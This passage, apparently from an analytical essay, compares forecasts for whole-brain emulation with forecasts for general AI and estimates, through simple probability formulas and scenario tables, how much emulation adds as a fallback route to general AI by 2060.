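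The Allen Institute also estimates three to eight years for a fly emulation and "a few decades" for a human one, but this estimate is hardly independent, because its investigator Anton Arkhipov co-wrote the report that Schons led. In the summary of that report, Zanichelli and colleagues say insect-scale emulations could arrive within the decade and cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

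Other neuroscientists expect a much longer wait. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 of them and asked for the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that an emulation would exist. The table gives the median answers.

| Animal | Schons | Survey, 10% | Survey, 50% | Survey, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | No date | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
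| Fly | About 2029–2034 | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |
| Mouse | 2030s | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | Late 2040s | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The survey required an emulation's behaviour to be indistinguishable from that of the brain it copied, and this demanding standard probably explains part of the gap. The dates are coarse because respondents chose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. Only 12% of the invited memory specialists and 7% of the other neuroscientists replied, but the invitation did not mention emulation, so enthusiasts had no special reason to take part.

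Past forecasts give some reason to prefer the later dates. According to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, Henry Markram promised in 2009 to simulate a human brain within ten years. Schons's mouse date also leaves little room for delay. MIT's McGovern Institute reports an estimate that just mapping a mouse brain will take another 10 to 15 years, and modellers would then need more time to turn the map into a working emulation.

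*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* suggests that Schons's forecast of a human emulation may describe a model with fixed connections, which could not learn a job. Schons lists plasticity among an emulation's requirements, but he does not say how well it would have to work by the late 2040s.

### Where the 2064 forecast comes from

Anders Sandberg's 2014 paper gives 2064 as the median arrival year for whole-brain emulation, counting only simulated futures in which it eventually arrives. AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* gives 2064 as his median prediction but leaves out this important condition.

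His program generated 100,000 futures. For each one, it randomly chose how much detail an emulation needs, how fast computing gets cheaper, and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. It also chose when serious research on scanning begins, at some point in the following 30 years, and how long scanning and neuroscience take after that. Emulation arrives when the slowest of the three requirements is ready:

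T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

Among the modeled futures in which emulation arrived, it did so before 2040 in only 2.4%, before 2053 in a quarter, and before 2080 in three-quarters. In 20% of all futures, computers never became good enough. Counting those futures as failures lowers the chance of emulation by 2064 from 50% to 40%. The 40% figure still assumes that brains are computable and that scans can capture what matters.

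The result depends heavily on the trend in computing. With an older set of data on computer prices, the median moved to 2059, but in 51% of those futures the hardware never became good enough. In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, Hanson complained that Sandberg had computing costs approach a permanent floor by about 2040 in that version. When Sandberg later tried exponential growth with no floor, the median moved to 2115 because his curve followed the slower long-run trend in computing and did not reflect the faster progress after 2000.

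Sandberg describes the inputs as "the author's own guesses", and some now look doubtful. Scanning was the last requirement to be ready in only 8% of his futures, but he did not estimate its cost. Schons's estimate of $100 billion for a first human wiring map suggests that scanning could cause far more delay. Hardware came last in 56% of futures, but it may cause less delay than that implies. A fairly detailed emulation might need 20,000 chips, a small fraction of those already in use, although a model that had to track individual proteins would need far more.

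### Emulation dates beside general AI dates

Metaculus is a website where people make forecasts and earn points for accuracy. As of October 2025, the collective estimate of 173 forecasters on its question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073.

The site's forecasters expect general AI about four decades sooner. A March 2026 copy of the question on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, shows an estimate of September 2032 from about 1,800 forecasters. According to The Decoder, a single system would have to meet all the conditions, including passing a two-hour Turing test in which the questioner tries to expose it as a machine.

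| Forecast | Date | What has to exist |
|---|---|---|
| General AI, Longterm Wiki's copy of Metaculus | September 2032 | One system with expert knowledge and robotic skills that passes a long Turing test |
| General AI, author of the 2026 memo | Probably 2031–2036 | No formal test |
| Human emulation, Asimov Press | Late 2040s, or 20–50 years later | A generic human brain model with a virtual body |
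| Human emulation, Sandberg | 2064, if ever | A one-to-one model of the brain's functions |
| Human emulation, Metaculus | November 2073 | A full emulation of a human brain |
| Human emulation, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | 2125 | Behaviour indistinguishable from the original's |

AISafety.info lists Hanson, Marcus and some surveyed AI researchers among those who expect general AI much later, perhaps more than a century from now. It adds that in 2024 Hanson still expected emulations to arrive before other forms of cheap general AI.

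Metaculus also has a question about the order of arrival, *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*. It will resolve as "yes" if a lasting and sane emulated human exists before any other digital system that can match most or all core human cognitive abilities, and as "ambiguous" if nobody achieves either by 2060. In October 2025, the forecast on the same question, under its longer title *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), was 1.3%, with 434 people taking part. The exact number deserves little trust, because forecasters may wait until 2060 to learn whether they were right, and few people can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 3% one.

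### How soon an emulation could follow general AI

According to the memo, emulation would come at least six to twelve months after general AI, even if AI took over all the analysis. Much of the remaining work is laboratory work, and greater intelligence can't make cells grow much faster.

| Step | Time | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how neurons behave and change | 3–12 months | Each batch of laboratory neurons takes 1–3 months to mature |
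| Testing the method on mice | 2–4 months | Technicians must scan at least one brain, and each correction takes weeks or months |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months | Chemical preparation takes several weeks, however many machines are available |

The steps mostly have to happen in order, because a mouse test means little without rules for the neurons, and nobody should destroy a human brain with a method that has failed on mice. Together they take 7 to 20 months. The author calls a total of about six months very optimistic, presumably allowing for some overlap, and more than 12 months more realistic.

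A fast scan would also need a lot of equipment. If scanning a human brain takes 16,000 microscope-years, finishing in three months requires 64,000 microscopes. The author assumes that about $10 billion would be spent on equipment, and that factories would build the microscopes while researchers study the neurons.

This schedule is a minimum for a project that has superintelligent AI, plenty of money and good luck. General AI only as capable as a good human researcher would take longer. On a question by will_aldred (2024), Metaculus forecasters gave only a 1% chance in November 2025 that human mind uploading would happen within five years of general AI. The two estimates are compatible, since a technically possible project could still attract no sponsor if cheaper AI already did the same work. Uploading also usually means copying a particular person, which is harder than building a generic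 emulation.

None of this extra help would be available in a fallback scenario, where general AI does not exist. Researchers would have only their existing, narrower tools, and Schons doubts that the gains from such tools would multiply across dozens of interdependent steps. Suppose half of a 20-year project is laboratory work that AI can't speed up. If AI made the other half ten times faster, the project would still take 11 years.

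According to the memo's estimate, spending $100 million on early research now would bring a later emulation forward by only about 0.3 months, because general AI would redo most of the work. If general AI never came, the same $100 million could save much more time.

### The fallback as a formula

Let p be the chance that learned systems reach general AI by a date T. Let q be the chance that emulation reaches it by T, given that learned systems have not. Then:

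P(general AI by T) = p + (1 − p)q

As an illustration, suppose that p is 0.8:

with q = 0.10: 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.82

with q = 0.01: 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.802

Emulation adds 2 percentage points in the optimistic case and 0.2 in the pessimistic one. The choice of T matters because q and the chance that learned systems succeed both grow with time. By 2040, q is close to zero on nearly every forecast above. By 2100 it might be substantial, but learned systems would have had 60 more years to succeed, leaving fewer cases where emulation would be needed.

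The 1.3% forecast on Metaculus sets a rough ceiling for 2060. In every future where emulation succeeds by then and learned systems do not, emulation came first. The added chance, (1 − p)q, can't be larger than the chance that emulation comes first, so anyone who accepts the forecast and sets p at 0.8 must also accept that:

q ≤ 0.013 ÷ 0.2 = 0.065

The optimistic value of 0.10 is higher than this, at least for 2060.

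A forecaster can't simply use an ordinary emulation forecast as q, because it includes emulations that people build with the help of general AI. If r is the chance of an emulation by T when learned systems have succeeded, then:

P(emulation by T) = p × r + (1 − p) × q

Someone could give emulation a 30% chance overall, with p at 0.8 and r at 0.36. The first term would then be 0.288, leaving 0.012 for the second, so q would be only 6%. A person can therefore be optimistic about emulation and still think it has very little chance of working as a fallback.

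### Causes of failure that emulation shares

Emulation depends on some of the same technology as learned systems, and tracing neurons is the clearest example. In one sample of human cortex, experts spent over 3.5 hours per neuron correcting the software's tracing. At that rate, checking a whole human brain would take about 300 billion hours. Even with Google's PATHFINDER software, it would take billions of hours. Emulating a human brain therefore requires machine learning to get much better at tracing, even if machine learning never produces general AI.

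Machine learning would probably also have to fill in some values that a scan misses, so the emulation could inherit the weakness that made learned systems fail.

Running an emulation requires chips, and the AI industry now pays for much of the progress in chip technology. A collapse in AI investment would probably slow the fall in computing prices that emulation needs to become affordable. A war that cut off the supply of advanced chips would hurt both emulation and learned systems.

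Emulations and learned systems share only some causes of failure. An emulation does not need a score for every attempt at a task or a huge record of how people manage projects, because the donor's brain already has the ability. But every shared cause lowers q.

### If learning methods stall

Emulation has its best chance if learning methods stop improving while chips remain plentiful and investors still want general AI. No published forecast seems to give q for this case, but the existing ones allow a rough estimate for 2060. In Sandberg's main simulation, about a third of all futures contain an emulation by then. The median neuroscientist in the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues gave a 40% chance that a preserved brain, together with recordings from other members of its species, could in theory yield an emulation with the original's long-term memories. A third factor has to cover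 whether anyone would pay for the project and whether the emulation could learn a job. Setting it at 60%, which is a guess, gives:

q ≈ 0.33 × 0.40 × 0.60 ≈ 0.08

This estimate may be too low because a generic emulation does not need its donor's memories, but it is probably too high in other respects. Sandberg ignored the cost of scanning, and the same neuroscientists gave human emulation only a 10% chance by 2075.

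The reason for the stall could raise or lower q. If networks lacked something that evolution had built into the brain, copying the brain would be a good way to get it. If no computer could do what brains do, q would be zero.

More money would help, but not immediately. According to the memo, hundreds of billions of dollars, about what now goes to AI, would bring emulation meaningfully closer. Investors would first have to agree that learned systems had stalled. If they did not agree until 2040, an emulation project would have 20 years to map a mouse, test it and map a human before 2060.

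### If computing or money runs short

A general shortage of computing would make emulation a much weaker fallback. In Sandberg's version with slower growth in computing, only a quarter of emulations arrived before 2101, so almost none would exist by 2060.

A shortage that affected only the training of larger models would do less harm. The chips expected to exist by the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations, so even if people couldn't train the next generation of learned systems, they might still have more than enough chips for a few emulations.

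Money would be harder to find. Investors who had just lost heavily on one route to general AI would be reluctant to fund another that needed tens of billions of dollars before it could earn anything. Governments might still fund brain research, but they would also be under pressure to cut budgets. For this case, 1% seems a reasonable guess for q by 2060.

### If learned systems work in software but not in bodies

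If general AI means an AI that can do most cognitive work, learned systems that could program, plan and do research would qualify even without a capable robot, and emulation would add nothing. Those systems would not qualify under the Metaculus definition, which also requires the robotic skill to assemble things from a demonstration or written instructions.

Capable software could help build an emulation, but it could also improve robots. If no skilled robot existed by 2060, the obstacle would probably be the hardware, which an emulation would also have to use.

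An emulation would help only if the obstacle was control. Suppose there was a 50% chance that one existed by 2060, a 20% chance that control was the obstacle, and a 50% chance that a copied brain could adapt to a robot's body. These are guesses too, and multiplying them gives a q of 5%.

### If governments halt AI development

Unlike most other failures, a political halt could stop learned systems even if they could have succeeded. Emulation could be a fallback in this case only if it remained legal. A ban on training very large models might not apply to emulation, but a ban on any human-level AI would.

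Governments would have a reason to choose the wider ban if partial emulations would help AI developers, as *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns. A government that had stopped AI research because it was dangerous might not want to fund a project that could restart it. If the rules had a 30% chance of permitting emulation, and its prospects were otherwise the same as when learning methods stall, q would be about 2%.

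The author of the memo gives a figure of 1% for a related case, in which the world agrees to a halt and emulations prove useful during it:

10% (emulations are useful in principle) × 10% (politics permits a halt, given that they are) = 1%

Both inputs are round guesses, and they concern safety, since "useful" here means that copies of trusted people would reduce the dangers of AI in a way that nothing cheaper could. An emulation could be general AI without being useful in this sense. The 1% also leaves out the chance that the halt would last long enough for anyone to finish an emulation, so it is neither q nor the amount that emulation adds.

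The author considers duration separately, by assuming that a halt has the same chance of collapsing every month:

P(halt lasts until the emulation is ready) = e^(−build time ÷ expected length of halt)

If the emulation took 12 months to build, a halt expected to last 12 months would last long enough about 37% of the time. But 12 months is plausible only if people already have very advanced AI and can use it to build the emulation. If governments stopped AI development before general AI existed, the work might take 25 years, and a halt expected to last ten years would last that long only about 8% of the time. Once the halt ended, developers could resume work on learned systems and might well finish before the emulation was ready.

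### Adding the cases together

To get a single figure for q, a forecaster has to estimate how likely each kind of failure is. The shares below are made up, and they leave out the failure in bodies because it does not prevent general AI in the cognitive sense.

| Why learned systems have not succeeded by 2060 | Share of failures | q in that case | Contribution to overall q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning methods stall | 50% | 8% | 4.0% |
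| Computing or money runs short | 25% | 1% | 0.25% |
| Governments halt AI development | 25% | 2% | 0.5% |
| All failures | 100% | | 4.75% |

With p at 0.8, emulation would add about 0.95 percentage points by 2060, below the Metaculus ceiling of 1.3. Most of that gain comes from cases where learning methods stall. If stalls made up only a fifth of the failures and the other two causes split the rest equally, q would fall to 2.8% and emulation would add just over half a percentage point.
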